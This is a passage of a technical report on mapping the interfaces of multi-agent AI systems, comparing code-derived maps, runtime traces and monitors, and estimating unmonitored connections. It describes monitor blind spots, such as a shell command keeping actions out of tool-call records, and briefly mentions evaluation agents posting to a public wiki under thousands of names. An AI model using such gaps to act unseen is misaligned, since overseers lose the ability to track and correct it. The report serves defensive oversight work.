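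AgentFlow recovered a median of 17 nodes and 28 edges per project. For Agent-Wiz the medians were 4 nodes and no edges, and for Agentic Radar they were 2.5 nodes and 2 edges. (Wang and colleagues also give a median of 208 nodes across the whole corpus. That figure counts differently, and comparing it with the 17 would be a mistake.)

Part of the difference arises because Agentic Radar crashed on 29 of the 60 projects, while AgentFlow timed out on one. On the 31 projects it could analyse, Agentic Radar found 352 control-flow edges, about 11 per project, and AgentFlow's average was also about 11. Agentic Radar's median was 2, which suggests that a few projects supplied most of its edges. Still, when it worked, it was not obviously worse than AgentFlow at finding possible transfers of control.

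AgentFlow's clearest advantage over the other mapping tools is in data flow. It recovered 1,222 data-flow edges, 39 memory objects and 60 control policies, while the others recovered none, so their users would need another way to find shared state and guards. The 60 policies are few compared with the 314 capabilities AgentFlow found in the same projects. But one policy can cover several tools, and many tools are harmless, so this is only weak evidence that unguarded tools are common.

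These figures all measure quantity, so a tool that invented connections would also score well on them. Better evidence of accuracy comes from the search for prompts that can influence sensitive tools. AgentFlow reported at least one such risk in 238 projects, or 4.4% of the corpus. In 129 of them, the tool could send data outside the system. Two of the researchers read the source code behind 100 individual reports and confirmed 73.

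For mapping purposes the result is better than 73%, because 98 of the 100 reported paths existed. Of the 27 reports the researchers rejected, 25 contained a real path through the program but wrongly classed the tool at the end of it as dangerous. Thirteen of those tools only read local files, seven ran read-only database queries, and five were restricted calculators. The result is encouraging, although the researchers were checking their own tool's output.

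They also examined 100 agents that had privileged tools but that AgentFlow had not reported, and found that it had missed a risk in nine. That 9% is a share of the unreported agents, not of all risks, so if there are far more unreported agents than reported ones, the missed risks could outnumber those AgentFlow found.

### Agent bills of materials

A code map is easier to review and compare over time if it has a standard format. Software already has one in the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the packages and versions in a program. In 2021 a US executive order instructed the standards agency NIST to issue guidance on giving purchasers such a list for each product (Radanliev, Maple and colleagues, 2026, *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs*). An *agent bill of materials* is a similar list of a system's agents, models, prompts, tools and memory, ideally with the links between them.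 *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* uses "agentic" differently, for an inventory that software agents keep up to date.

Existing products often leave out the links. Wang and colleagues ran AgentFlow and three inventory tools, from Trusera, Drako and Cisco, on 100 projects.

| Tool | Components | Links | What the links connect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFlow | 2,295 | 1,008 | Mostly agents with their tools, models, prompts, memory and other agents |
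| Trusera | 3,615 | 0 | – |
| Drako | 971 | 107 | No agent with any of its parts |
| Cisco | 141 | 22 | Almost all agents with models |

Trusera's list is the longest, but it consists largely of models and software packages and contains no agents. A security team could use it to check whether a vulnerable package is present, but not to find out which agent can send email.

AgentFlow's bill of materials lists 565 capabilities but only 403 links between an agent and a capability. Even if every link leads to a different capability, at least 162 capabilities (29%) have no agent attached. Some are probably leftover code, but others may be tools that an agent receives in a way AgentFlow doesn't recognise, so the unattached capabilities are a reasonable place to start looking for unknown interfaces.

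None of this covers monitoring, which other formats try to add. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes fields for approval gates, delegation between agents, shared memory and the scope of an agent's credentials. Other fields record whether the system logs prompts, tool calls, retrievals, approvals and writes to memory. A team that fills these in honestly has a first list of known interfaces that are not logged. The main fields do not include who reviews the logs, so they would not show whether anyone reads them.

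Dutta and Moharir filled in the format for 13 open-source agents and scored each on whether an investigator could reconstruct an incident. Coding agents averaged 34.6 out of 100, and agents that answer questions from retrieved documents averaged 21.0. The scores describe the published software, and a company that installs one of these agents may add better logging.

Dutta and Moharir also made 33 changes to the completed forms, such as removing an approval gate or turning off a log, and their comparison program identified all 33. This was an easy test, because the program compares the same fields that they changed. If a developer removes the approval gate from the code and forgets to update the form, the program won't detect the change. They acknowledge that the method depends on accurate declarations. Generating as many of the fields as possible from the code would help, though some, such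 as how long a company keeps its logs, may not be in the code.

Hao and Tan (2026), in *MCP Pitfall Lab*, propose a Semantic MCP-BOM for individual tool servers. It records what each tool does, which parameters are risky, whether the server validates them, and whether it keeps an audit log that includes the arguments. It can flag a missing log as well as a missing check, which AgentFlow's graph can't. They tried it on three workflows, each with a careless and an improved version of the server, and looked for four kinds of mistake.

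The check found all 12 mistakes in the 24 cases, but it also raised 9 false alarms in the 12 cases where there was nothing to find. Its F1 score, a common measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, was

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 12}{2 \times 12 + 9 + 0} \approx 0.727.$$

A program that flagged all 24 cases would have 12 false alarms and score 24/36 ≈ 0.667, so the check is only slightly better than flagging everything. The fields may still be worth recording, since a reviewer who knows that a server has no audit log can act on that without any score.

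Hao and Tan don't use these fields alone to conclude that data has flowed from one tool to another. A server may offer one tool that reads private email and another that posts messages, but only a record of a run can prove that private text went from the inbox into a message. The possibility of that flow is still enough reason to draw an arrow between the two tools on a map of interfaces.

Agent bills of materials do not yet have an agreed format. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) proposes another agent bill of materials with a published schema. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that adds goals, decisions and actions from live runs, because an inventory of parts cannot show how a bad instruction spread from one agent to the next. A company that collects these documents from several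 suppliers may have to translate between formats before it can combine the maps.

### What a code map gets wrong

AgentFlow cannot predict what a language model will do, so it keeps every connection that the program's structure permits, an approach known as *over-approximation*. This suits a map of interfaces, since a connection the model has never used still needs an owner and possibly a guard. The drawback is extra work when the map includes connections that can never occur, for example on a branch whose condition is never true. Xavier and colleagues also treat every branch as possible, and they have not measured how many false alarms this causes.

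Omissions are harder to deal with, because a missing arrow looks the same as a connection that doesn't exist. Several of the nine risks AgentFlow missed involved tools that the program attaches only while it is running. MCP makes this easy, because the code may contain only a server's address, and the agent gets the list of tools from the server. Whoever runs the server can later add a tool without any change to the customer's code, which leaves the code map out of date. Some frameworks also let a running system add agents or change which agents may hand work to which others. Xavier and colleagues point out that their guarantees then lapse unless somebody checks the new graph.

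Other missed risks involved wrappers that developers had written themselves. For example, every agent in a company might call its tools through a custom function, `run_step`, which takes the tool's name as text. AgentFlow has rules for the frameworks' constructs but not for `run_step`, so the map may omit all the tools called through it. Experienced teams often write such wrappers to keep their code tidy, so the map may be least complete for the tidiest code. A reviewer can search for functions that take the name of a tool or agent as an argument and add their connections to the map by hand.

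AgentFlow's coverage is also limited by design. It handles five frameworks, all in Python, and Wang and colleagues expect to keep updating its rules as the frameworks change. They exclude finished agent products such as Claude Code and OpenClaw, as well as low-code systems such as Dify, in which people build agents mostly through menus and diagrams. Agent-Wiz and Agentic Radar recover less from Python programs than AgentFlow does, but both can read workflows from n8n, a low-code automation product, according to Repello and SPLX's *Agentic Radar* project page. A company with both kinds of agent might need more than one tool. Departments that set up their own agents without programmers are likely to use low-code products, and a scan of the company's Python code would miss those agents.

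Some interfaces depend on settings outside the agents' code. An analyst reading only that code would probably not have found the write access to OpenAI's package store or the internet connection in Anthropic's supposedly offline tests. Analysts have to add access rules and network settings to the code map separately.

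## What can be mapped while the system runs?

A *runtime map* contains only interfaces that the system used while someone was recording. It can show interfaces that a code map may lack, such as a tool that an MCP server added yesterday or a connection that a network setting opened by accident.

### How a trace holds together

Mapping a running system usually starts with a trace, which records the steps of a task. *Distributed tracing* produces a trace when those steps run in several programs, and each recorded step is called a *span*.

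For the complaint about the broken kettle, the orchestrator's tracing code picks a random identifier for the whole task, say 7f, and another for its first step, a1. When the orchestrator assigns the refund, it sends both identifiers with the request. The refund agent's code keeps 7f, picks b2 for its step and records a1 as the parent. Its call to the payments server is another step, c3, so the server receives 7f and c3. Engineers call this handover *context propagation*. Each program sends a record of each of its steps, called a span, to a common store, where software links each span to its parent.

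| Task | Step | Parent | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7f | a1 | none | Orchestrator receives the complaint |
| 7f | b2 | a1 | Refund agent starts work |
| 7f | c3 | b2 | Refund agent calls the payments server |
| 7f | d4 | c3 | Payments server handles the call |
| 7f | e5 | d4 | Payments server calls the card processor |

An analyst can turn this into a map by drawing an arrow wherever a span and its parent belong to different components. This gives an arrow from the orchestrator to the refund agent and another from the refund agent to the payments server. The arrow to the card processor has weaker evidence, because the card processor contributed no span and only the address recorded by the payments server points to it.

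Now suppose the payments server ignores the identifiers it receives. Its tracing code finds no parent, so it treats the call as a new task and assigns a new identifier, 9c. Steps d4 and e5 are then recorded under 9c, and d4 has no parent. The store now holds one record of a complaint that ends in a tool call and another of a card refund with no apparent request, and neither looks damaged. If *k* links break in this way, one task becomes *k* + 1 separate records.

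An analyst can look for such breaks by listing the spans that have no parent. A payments server shouldn't be starting tasks, so if its spans often appear at the top of a trace, either its callers don't send the identifiers or the server doesn't read them. If a component passes the identifiers on but doesn't record a span, the map leaves it out and shows a false direct link between the components on either side of it. If the component records a span but the record is lost on the way to the store, its children's spans refer to a parent that isn't in the store, and an analyst can easily search for those missing parents.

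Matching times may work to repair a broken trace when a call takes a fraction of a second on a quiet server, but not for slower connections. Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, searched 45 real coding-agent sessions for those that reused something an earlier session had produced. Matching the content linked 24 pairs of sessions. A rule that links sessions less than ten minutes apart found only six of those pairs, because the median gap was 8.8 days.

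### OpenTelemetry and MCP

Spans from different programs are only comparable if the programs use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, maintains common formats for traces and similar records, and has been working on a vocabulary for AI agents. A spring 2026 version of its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists eight operations, including calling a model, creating an agent, invoking an agent, executing a tool and retrieving stored information. The list has no name for writing to memory or asking for human approval, although developers may add their own.

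If the shop applied these conventions in all three agents, its traces would cover twelve of the eighteen arrows: the six between the agents and the model, the four between the orchestrator and its sub-agents, and the two between the refund agent and the payments server. The employee's two arrows would need a custom span. Whether the traces cover the card processor's two depends on the payments server. The notes file's two might appear as tool calls if the agents open the file through a tool, but quite possibly without the file's name.

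The file name may be missing because the conventions leave content out by default. Spans include full prompts, tool calls and tool results only if a developer opts in, according to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*. This caution is reasonable, because Khan and K S found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 raw log records, spread over 16 of their 45 sessions. Spans without content are enough to draw most arrows, but a reviewer needs the content to judge what passed along them.

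The OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions are still unfinished. Version 1.39 added MCP, and version 1.41 separated calls to remote agents from calls to agents in the same process, according to Greptime (2026), a database company. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved the AI conventions into their own repository in June and that this repository had no official release by 21 August. The conventions still had "Development" status, so names can change.

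Software that claims to follow the OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions often does so only in part. Groves (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, ranked the main tracing libraries. Groves works for Datadog, which sells monitoring, and calls the ranking personal, but some of the faults are concrete enough to check. One library, OpenLIT, stores tool calls as notes on the parent span instead of giving each call its own span, so a program that maps the system by linking parent spans to child spans would find no tools. Other libraries rename fields on the way to storage, so a dashboard looking for the standard names shows zeros and no error. Where a framework already produces spans, adding a separate tracing library can record every call twice. Groves recommends looking at the raw spans before trusting any claim of compatibility.

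Since the July release, MCP has had its own rule for passing identifiers, which go in the message's `_meta` field under the names `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`. Model Context Protocol explains that the rule was written because developers had already begun passing identifiers this way, and slightly different names would break the trace. The rule fixes the format for programs that pass identifiers on, but doesn't require any program to do so.

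Whether the trace stays intact depends on the developer kit. Kludex (2026) added client and server spans to the Python kit, but they aren't recorded until the user sets up OpenTelemetry. The Ruby kit, following the TypeScript one, only guarantees that the trace context fields arrive unchanged and leaves the rest to the developer (*Support W3C Trace Context Propagation via _meta per SEP-414*). Strands Agents, an agent framework, adds trace identifiers to outgoing tool calls. Its own code reads them only on servers that run in the same process as the agent, though version 2 of the Python kit now reads them natively. A company with servers in several languages should test each one with a single traced call to see how far the trace gets.

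Dotis (2026), in *MCP got an update, and OTel got a promotion*, claims that most AI monitoring tools stop tracing at the tool call. Her employer sells one that continues into the server, so she has an interest in the comparison.

The `baggage` field can also carry facts about the task. A Kubernetes working group, which writes standards for software that runs across many machines, proposes using it for the identifier of the user who delegated authority to the agent. A reviewer could then see which user the payments server acted for. But every component later in the chain also receives the identifier, including those that belong to other companies.

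### Five places to observe

Traces from the agent framework are one source among several, and each of the others shows some interfaces that the framework can't.

| Observation point | Interfaces it shows | Interfaces it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework instrumentation | Agents with models, other agents and declared tools | Whatever a tool starts; components built without the framework | Code in every agent, with updates when the framework changes |
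| Gateway in front of tools | Calls routed through the gateway | Tools that agents call directly or run locally; what the server does next | One more service, on which every tool call depends |
| Network records | Connections between machines, planned or not | Exchanges within one machine; the content of encrypted traffic | Low for addresses and volumes, higher for decrypted content |
| Operating-system records | Files, processes and connections on one machine | Work done on other machines; the reason for an action | Administrator access and a great many events |
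| Credential and billing logs | Use of paid or password-protected services, even by unlisted agents | Free and internal connections; usually the content | Cheap to collect, but coarse and often late |

The first two rows share a weakness. A monitor at the tool-call layer records only the actions that an agent declares. If the refund agent calls a tool named `run_script`, the trace shows that the tool ran and finished without error, but not that the script opened a customer database. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that one shell command is enough to keep the rest of the work out of the framework's records.

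A monitor at the system boundary has the opposite problem. Its coverage doesn't depend on what the agent declares, but it can't show what prompted an operation. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) places such a monitor around a whole virtual machine, which adds about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 to each network request. The monitor records the same file and network operations whether the agent makes a declared tool call or runs a script it wrote itself. A write to the customer database also looks the same whether an employee or a malicious web page prompted it.

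AgentSight records both the declared intention and the effect. It uses eBPF, which runs small, verified programs inside the core of the operating system. One set of probes reads the agent's exchange with the model after the encryption library has decrypted it. Another records when processes start, files open and connections begin. AgentSight then links an action to the model's text if the process that performed it descends from the agent's own process, the action follows a response within 100 to 500 milliseconds, or a file name or command from the response reappears in the action.

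AgentSight doesn't require changes to the agent's code, which makes it attractive for products that a company bought and can't edit. In tests with Claude Code, it slowed three programming jobs by an average of 2.9% (range 0.4% to 4.9%). These figures are rough because each job ran only three times with AgentSight and three times without, all on one server.

In the trial most interesting for mapping, six sub-agents wrote software together, and the records showed them delaying each other because they needed locks on the same files. Waiting for locks connects agents through shared state, and that connection is hard to find in code. Zheng and colleagues present the trial as a demonstration and don't say how often AgentSight attributes an action to the wrong response. A map is most needed when several sub-agents are busy at once, but attribution by time is probably least reliable then.

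Network records give less detail about each exchange, but they cover machines whose owners never installed monitoring software. They helped in the OpenAI case, where a security tool flagged unusual network traffic from a test run. In the refund example, they would show that the shop's machine contacts the model's host and the payments server. If all three agents run on that machine, the records don't show which agent made each connection, and they omit the notes file because it never leaves the disk.

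A gateway gives cleaner data about the calls it handles. IBM's *OpenTelemetry Integration*, which documents the ContextForge gateway, describes a span for every incoming request and further spans for the MCP exchange behind it. ContextForge passes on trace identifiers in unpooled sessions. Operators who turn on pooling, which reuses open connections to save time, should therefore check whether traces are still linked.

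Credential and billing logs can reveal agents missing from the inventory, since even an unlisted agent has to log in somewhere and somebody pays for its model. Comparing the bill with traces can also reveal untraced calls. The OpenTelemetry conventions include the number of tokens each model call uses, and tokens are the fragments of text that providers charge for. Suppose the traces for October add up to 41 million tokens and the bill is for 50 million. Much of the nine million difference, 18% of the bill, may have come from untraced calls. Some may only reflect different ways of counting stored prompts, so the difference is more useful as a reason to investigate than as a measurement.

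This kind of evidence is less useful when several agents share a login. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) audited Agentverse, a platform that hosts agents, and found that it stores secrets per account, not per agent. If five agents in an account use one payment key, the payment provider's log can show that the account paid but not which agent did. Giving each agent its own credential takes little work and makes every later log more useful. The audit also found that Agentverse keeps logs only for a rolling window and offers no way to search them, so a customer who wants to map the system has to keep copying them elsewhere.

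A team choosing between these sources should use at least one that records what the agents declared and one that records what the machines did, because two sources of the same type tend to miss the same interfaces. If the operating system shows a connection that is missing from the agents' traces, the team has found either a tracing fault or an interface that the traces would never have revealed.

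### Order and reliance

A trace shows which step caused which, but it doesn't necessarily show where information went. Suppose the orchestrator asks the refund agent to look up an order and then asks the letter agent which greeting the shop prefers. The two steps are next to each other in the trace, but no information passes between them. Later, the letter agent reads the refund agent's notes file and uses it to write the letter. If the trace doesn't record file access, it won't show this connection.

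*GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) separates these two relations by representing each run as one graph with two sets of edges. *Execution edges* record which agent acted and where control went next, and they come straight from the trace. *Dependency edges* record that a step used something an earlier step had produced or changed. In Zhao's example, an agent reads a price, holds a reservation and then confirms it. The confirmation depends on the price still being current, so if the price changes in between, the booking goes wrong even though every step ran in the right order.

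No trace states what a step relied on, so Zhao grades each dependency edge by how it is known. An edge is *observed* if the trace shows both steps touching the same resource, such as a named file or a row in a database. It is *declared* if developers added logging to record the access. Otherwise it is *inferred* from an assumption, and the weakest assumption is that every step used everything before it. For a run of *n* steps, that gives

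$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

dependency edges, or 190 for a run of 20 steps. The number depends only on the length of the run, so an analyst who draws all 190 has learned nothing about this run in particular.

Even an observed edge shows only that two steps had access to the same thing. In one of Zhao's datasets, a step that changes a database gets an edge from every earlier step that read from it, because the trace doesn't show which of those reads mattered. This is a serious limitation for explaining a failure, but a smaller one for mapping interfaces, which only requires knowing that data could pass.

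A recorder that logs only the start of each action would list failed writes as done. Khan and K S found that 40 of 3,548 file changes (1.1%) were requested but never succeeded. A failed write may still be worth investigating, since it shows that an agent tried to use a connection that may not be on the map.

Zhao also tested whether dependency edges help predict which runs fail, and found little evidence that they do. He compared the edges recovered from six collections of agent runs with altered versions, in which each step had the same number of dependencies but on different earlier steps. A model using the real edges predicted failure no better than one using the altered edges. The average difference was −0.0003 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

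The test was narrow, because two of the model's four measurements could not change under the rewiring. It also concerned prediction, and an edge can be real without being a useful predictor. Still, the result is a reason not to trust a dependency graph just because it looks detailed. An analyst should keep the grade next to each arrow, so that anyone who sees a copy of the map can tell which arrows are guesses.

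### How complete a runtime map is

There is little direct evidence on how much of an agent system a runtime map captures. The best evidence comes from conventional software, mainly *microservices*, the small, separately running programs that make up many large applications. Programmers decide in advance how these programs call one another, so microservices should be easier to map than agents.

*Lifting the veil on Meta's microservice architecture* (Huye, Shkuro and Sambasivan, 2023) examined one of the largest microservice systems. Meta had more than 18,500 active services running in over 12 million copies, according to Abhishek Tiwari's *Microservice Architecture of Meta*. Mapping the services completely would require checking about 342 million possible directed connections (18,500 × 18,499), too many to do by hand.

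Some tools learn a model of the system and then rely on it, though the connections in that model may no longer exist. Huye and colleagues therefore described how the set of services at Meta grows and turns over. They also estimated how much various obstacles to measurement distort the results, so even Meta, whose own engineers were among the researchers, could not assume its traces were accurate.

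Huye, Liu and Sambasivan (2024) tried to reconstruct the paths of requests from traces recorded by the Chinese company Alibaba, but many traces were inconsistent about which service had called which. When they discarded the inconsistent traces, they could accurately reconstruct 58.32% of the 2021 traces and 86.42% of the 2022 traces, according to the DOCC Lab at Tufts University. Their repair method, Casper, raised these shares to 83.82% and 98.6%.

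Much of the loss was therefore repairable, but about one trace in six from 2021 could not be repaired. The difference between the two years also shows that one company's figure can't be assumed to apply to another company, let alone to a system of agents. A team can still use the same method of checking by counting how many of its own traces contradict themselves.

Sampling causes a further loss. Busy systems often keep only a fraction of their traces to save money. If a system keeps each trace with probability *p*, independently of the others, then an interface used in *n* tasks appears on the map with probability

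$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

At a sampling rate of 1%, an interface used in 1,000 tasks is almost certain to appear, but one used in 20 tasks has only an 18% chance. The map will look convincing because it shows all the familiar connections, but it will miss some that people rarely use or think about. A remedy that adds little overhead is to sample the full traces but count every exchange between each pair of components.

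### Why maps of agents go out of date faster

Agents also cause connections to change, partly because they can find tools while they run. In *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026), IBM researchers Steinder and Franke contrast agents with ordinary services, which communicate along paths that engineers have planned and tested. Agents work out their own patterns of interaction as they go, so nobody can validate all of those patterns in advance. Permissions are also harder to settle, since an administrator can't list the services an agent will need if it discovers them during the task. Steinder and Franke argue from how agents work and don't measure how often agents' connections change.

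The other cause is that some systems create sub-agents for each task. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes frameworks such as Hermes, which builds sub-agents from the available skills and tools to suit the user's request, and notes that plans keep changing as the task proceeds. With ten tools available, a sub-agent could receive any of 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 non-empty sets of tools, and some of these sets may occur only once.

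Periodic scans work badly for short-lived sub-agents. A sub-agent that runs for four minutes has a 4/1,440, or about 0.3%, chance of being running when a daily scan happens at a random moment. The system therefore has to record each sub-agent at creation, along with its parent and tools. OpenTelemetry's conventions include a span for creating an agent, but they describe it as mainly for remote agent services. A team whose sub-agents run inside the orchestrator's process should check whether creating them leaves a record.

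A map that gives every sub-agent its own node grows without limit and soon becomes unreadable. It is better to group sub-agents by the instructions and tools they received, much as Meta's 12 million service instances are grouped into 18,500 services. A group should split as soon as one member has a tool that the others lack. Otherwise, if one sub-agent in a thousand could send email, for example, the map would not show it.

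The map also depends on the period of observation. If an analyst keeps every arrow ever seen, the map fills up with connections that no longer exist, but if they keep only last week's, a connection used once a month is missing three weeks out of four. Storage limits can shorten this period without anyone noticing. In the sessions that Khan and K S studied, 48.1% of the transcript data lay beyond a 2-megabyte limit like those in some viewing tools, and 19 of the 45 sessions lasted more than a day. Recording when each arrow first and last appeared avoids most of the problem, because the analyst can then keep old arrows without presenting them as current.

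## How are the maps compared to produce a ranked list of gaps?

Comparing a system's code map with its runtime map sorts the interfaces into those in both maps, those only in the code and those only at run time. An analyst then marks which interfaces somebody monitors and ranks the rest.

Engineers already compare maps of ordinary software, usually a design with the code. *Live Architecture Models for Cloud-Native Architecture-as-Code* (2026) traces this to software reflexion models, in which a developer first matches parts of the code to parts of the design. A program can then list the relationships found in both and those found in only one. *CATMA* (2024) presents a tool for microservices that compares a complete model built from code with one built from the running system, a comparison its developers believed was new.

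In a comparison of design and code, the design shows how the system should be. Neither a code map nor a runtime map does this, so a mismatch between them means only that one map contains something the other lacks, not that the system is faulty. Someone then has to find out why the maps differ.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a shop's orchestrator O directs a research agent R, a refund agent F and a mail agent M. Between them they can reach the web, a customer database, a payment server, an email service and a memory store. To keep the list short, each connection appears once, in the direction of the request or the stored data, and the list leaves out the language model and human approvers.

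| Found in | Interfaces | Monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Both maps | O → R, O → F, O → M, R → web, R → database, F → database, F → payment, M → email | All except R → database |
| Code map only | R → memory, memory → F, M → database, O → payment | None |
| Runtime map only | R → M, payment → outside fraud service | None |

The code map has 12 interfaces, the runtime map has 10, and 8 are in both, so the shop knows of 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 interfaces. Seven of them are monitored, so coverage is 7 of 14, or 50%. The shop would have reported 7 of 10 (70%) with only the runtime map and 7 of 12 (58%) with only the code map.

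### Making the maps comparable

The comparison works only if both maps use the same names. The code may refer to the email service as `send_email` while the network records show only an address. If nobody matches the two, M → email appears once as a code-only interface and once as a runtime-only interface. The list grows to 15 and the overlap shrinks to 7, although the system hasn't changed.

Both maps also need the same rule about what counts as one connection. *Evaluating Asynchronous Semantics in Trace-Discovered Resilience Models* (2025) maps a demonstration system in which a checkout service puts messages in a queue, and the accounting and fraud-detection services take them out. The map has three arrows if the queue counts as a component and two if it doesn't. The shop's memory store can also be treated either way, so R → memory → F could be drawn as a single arrow from R to F. Keeping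 the store as a component is better here, because another agent may start reading from it.

The number of arrows in that demonstration system also varied between runs, from 22 to 30 with a median of 23. A run with 23 arrows lacks at least seven that the fullest run recorded, so a team should combine several runs before comparing maps. Wang and colleagues' comparison showed that code maps similarly vary with the tool that produces them.

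A team with several code-mapping tools can pool their findings or keep only those the tools agree on. *Comparison of Static Analysis Architecture Recovery Tools for Microservice Applications* (2024) reports a test of both approaches. None of the combinations that kept only shared findings produced false positives. Pooling found up to 98% of what was there, but some pooled sets contained many false positives. Pooling is better for finding gaps, because someone can check a false connection in an hour, but a missing one may go unnoticed.

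### Reading the differences

R → database appears in both maps, which shows without further investigation that the research agent can query customer records and does so. Nobody monitors these queries.

A code-only interface is harder to interpret. The system may never have used it, the recording may have missed it, or the analysis may have included a connection that can't occur. R → memory and memory → F could easily be in constant use, since traces often leave out file access. The team can check when the memory store last changed. M → database might be used only in rare cases, such as looking up an address that is missing from an order, and a test order without an address would show whether this happens. O → payment might be a permission left over from an early version in which the orchestrator paid refunds itself.

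A recording that seems thorough may still miss connections that are rarely used. *Zero-Instrumentation Dependency Discovery for Guided Microservice Migration Using eBPF* (2026) describes a recorder that recovered the known connections of a 20-service test system in three minutes, but its developers have no evidence about paths that seldom run.

An interface that appears only in the runtime map is one the code map missed, and whatever caused the miss may have hidden other interfaces too. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph* (2026) applies this idea to conventional programs. Its system collects calls that occurred at run time but are missing from the static call graph, and an AI agent proposes an explanation for why each is missing. The system then tests each explanation by instrumenting the program, writing a small test case that reproduces the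 failure and inserting a warning in the analysis tool.

The shop should investigate the cause of R → M in the same way. If sub-agents look each other up in a registry, all six directed connections among R, F and M are possible, and the map needs five more arrows. If someone entered the mail agent's address in R's settings, R → M may be the only connection. The rest of the example assumes this second case. The call to the fraud service is simpler to explain, because the code that makes it is on the payment server and the shop never had that code to analyse.

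### Estimating what both maps missed

An interface may also be missing from both maps. *Capture-recapture*, a method biologists use to count animals, gives a rough estimate of how many such interfaces there are. As *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains, a biologist catches some animals, tags and releases them, and later catches some more. If many of the second catch have tags, the population is probably small. Others have used the method to estimate the number of faults in software. *Bias reduction in traceroute sampling* (2007) adapts it to maps of the Internet, with connections in place of animals.

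In the example, the runtime map found 8 of the 12 interfaces on the code map, or two thirds. If it found two thirds of all interfaces, then its 10 interfaces are two thirds of 15:

$$\hat N = \frac{12 \times 10}{8} = 15.$$

The shop knows of 14, so perhaps one is missing from both maps.

The numbers are small, and a correction known as the Chapman estimator suits them better. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026), which uses it to count markets on a topic, gives the formula and its variance. Here it gives

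$$\hat N = \frac{13 \times 11}{9} - 1 \approx 14.9,$$

with a standard error of about 1.2. The usual 95% interval runs from 12.6 to 17.2. Since 14 interfaces certainly exist, that means somewhere between none and three are missing. This interval allows for chance, but not for the possibility that the method's assumptions are wrong.

*Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) lists three common assumptions: the samples are independent, the population doesn't change between them, and every member has the same chance of appearing in a given sample. All three are hard to meet in agent systems. For example, an agent that finds a new tool between the two mappings changes the population, and a connection used a thousand times a day is easier to record than one used once a month.

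Unequal chances wouldn't matter much if the interfaces that are hard for one map were no harder than average for the other. The estimate becomes too low when the same interfaces are hard to see in both. Suppose a system really has 20 interfaces, 10 ordinary and 10 awkward, and each map finds 80% of the ordinary ones and 20% of the awkward ones. On average:

| | Ordinary (10) | Awkward (10) | Total (20) |
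|---|---|---|---|
| On each map | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| On both maps | 6.4 | 0.4 | 6.8 |
| On at least one | 9.6 | 3.6 | 13.2 |

The formula gives 10 × 10 / 6.8 ≈ 14.7. The team would find 13 interfaces and estimate a total of 15, which is five too low. The overlap consists almost entirely of ordinary interfaces, which makes each map look more thorough than it is.

A map can miss one kind of connection far more often than another. *AS Relationships* compares a map of the Internet with what network operators reported about their own connections. The map contained 86.7% of the 218 links between customers and providers, but only 38.7% of the 865 links between peers. In agent systems, connections through plain files are likely to be the kind missed more often, because code analysis and traces can each miss them for unrelated reasons.

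If many interfaces were hard to find in code but easy to record, such as tools that an agent discovers while running, the estimate would instead be too high. Two maps alone can't show which effect is larger.

Sun and colleagues deal with this by assuming a range for the dependence instead of assuming independence. Among the 12 interfaces on the shop's code map, the runtime map has 8 and lacks 4, which is odds of two to one. Independence would mean the same odds for interfaces that aren't on the code map. The runtime map has 2 of those, so it should lack 1. If the odds there were five times worse, it would lack 5. In general, with *θ* as the ratio between the two odds,

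$$\text{missing from both} = \theta \times \frac{4 \times 2}{8} = \theta.$$

A shop that considers any value of *θ* from 1 to 5 plausible should therefore report one to five missing interfaces, before allowing for chance. With five missing, the total would be 19 and true coverage would be 7 of 19, or 37%. Choosing the range takes judgement, but so does reporting a single total of 15, which assumes that *θ* is exactly 1.

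More lists would help somewhat. According to *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014), capture-recapture needs at least four inspectors to give suitable estimates of the number of defects in a document. The shop could use network records and credential logs as further lists, but two logs from the same framework would mostly miss the same interfaces. Adding lists also doesn't help with an interface that none of the methods could have found. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) makes this point about a related estimate for parts of prompts.

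No published work seems to have used capture-recapture to count the interfaces of an agent system. The nearest case involves agents in an OpenAI evaluation that wrote to a public wiki under some 3,100 names between May and July 2026. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (Lütje, 2026) estimates how many runs of the evaluation were involved. Each run received a random calendar date, which agents used to identify themselves, and 332 of the 365 possible dates appeared. About 876 random draws would be expected to produce that many different dates, with a 95% interval of roughly 780 to 1,000. Other ways of reconstructing the runs gave estimates from 800 to 1,400.

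Lütje also tried several capture-recapture-style estimators on a known quantity, the number of dates in a calendar, and one of them gave 365.3. A team can run a similar test on interfaces by adding a few harmless connections of different kinds, without telling the people who make the maps, and counting how many appear on each map. If both maps miss a test file, for example, the team learns of a shared gap that the formula could not reveal.

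Other recent work estimates agents' failures rather than their connections. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses 5,001 sessions with coding agents to estimate the probability of kinds of failure that testing has not yet revealed. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026), in which agents do the searching, recommends reporting the share of items found as an interval and checking it with an audit.

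An audit of the shop's map would test pairs of components that have no arrow between them. The example has ten components, so there are 90 possible directed connections, of which 76 have no arrow. A tester who picked 20 of the 76 at random and found nothing could still have missed several interfaces. If the map lacked nine, there would be about a 5% chance that the sample included none of them. It makes more sense to test every pair that leads to the payment server or the database.

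### Ranking by what stays reachable

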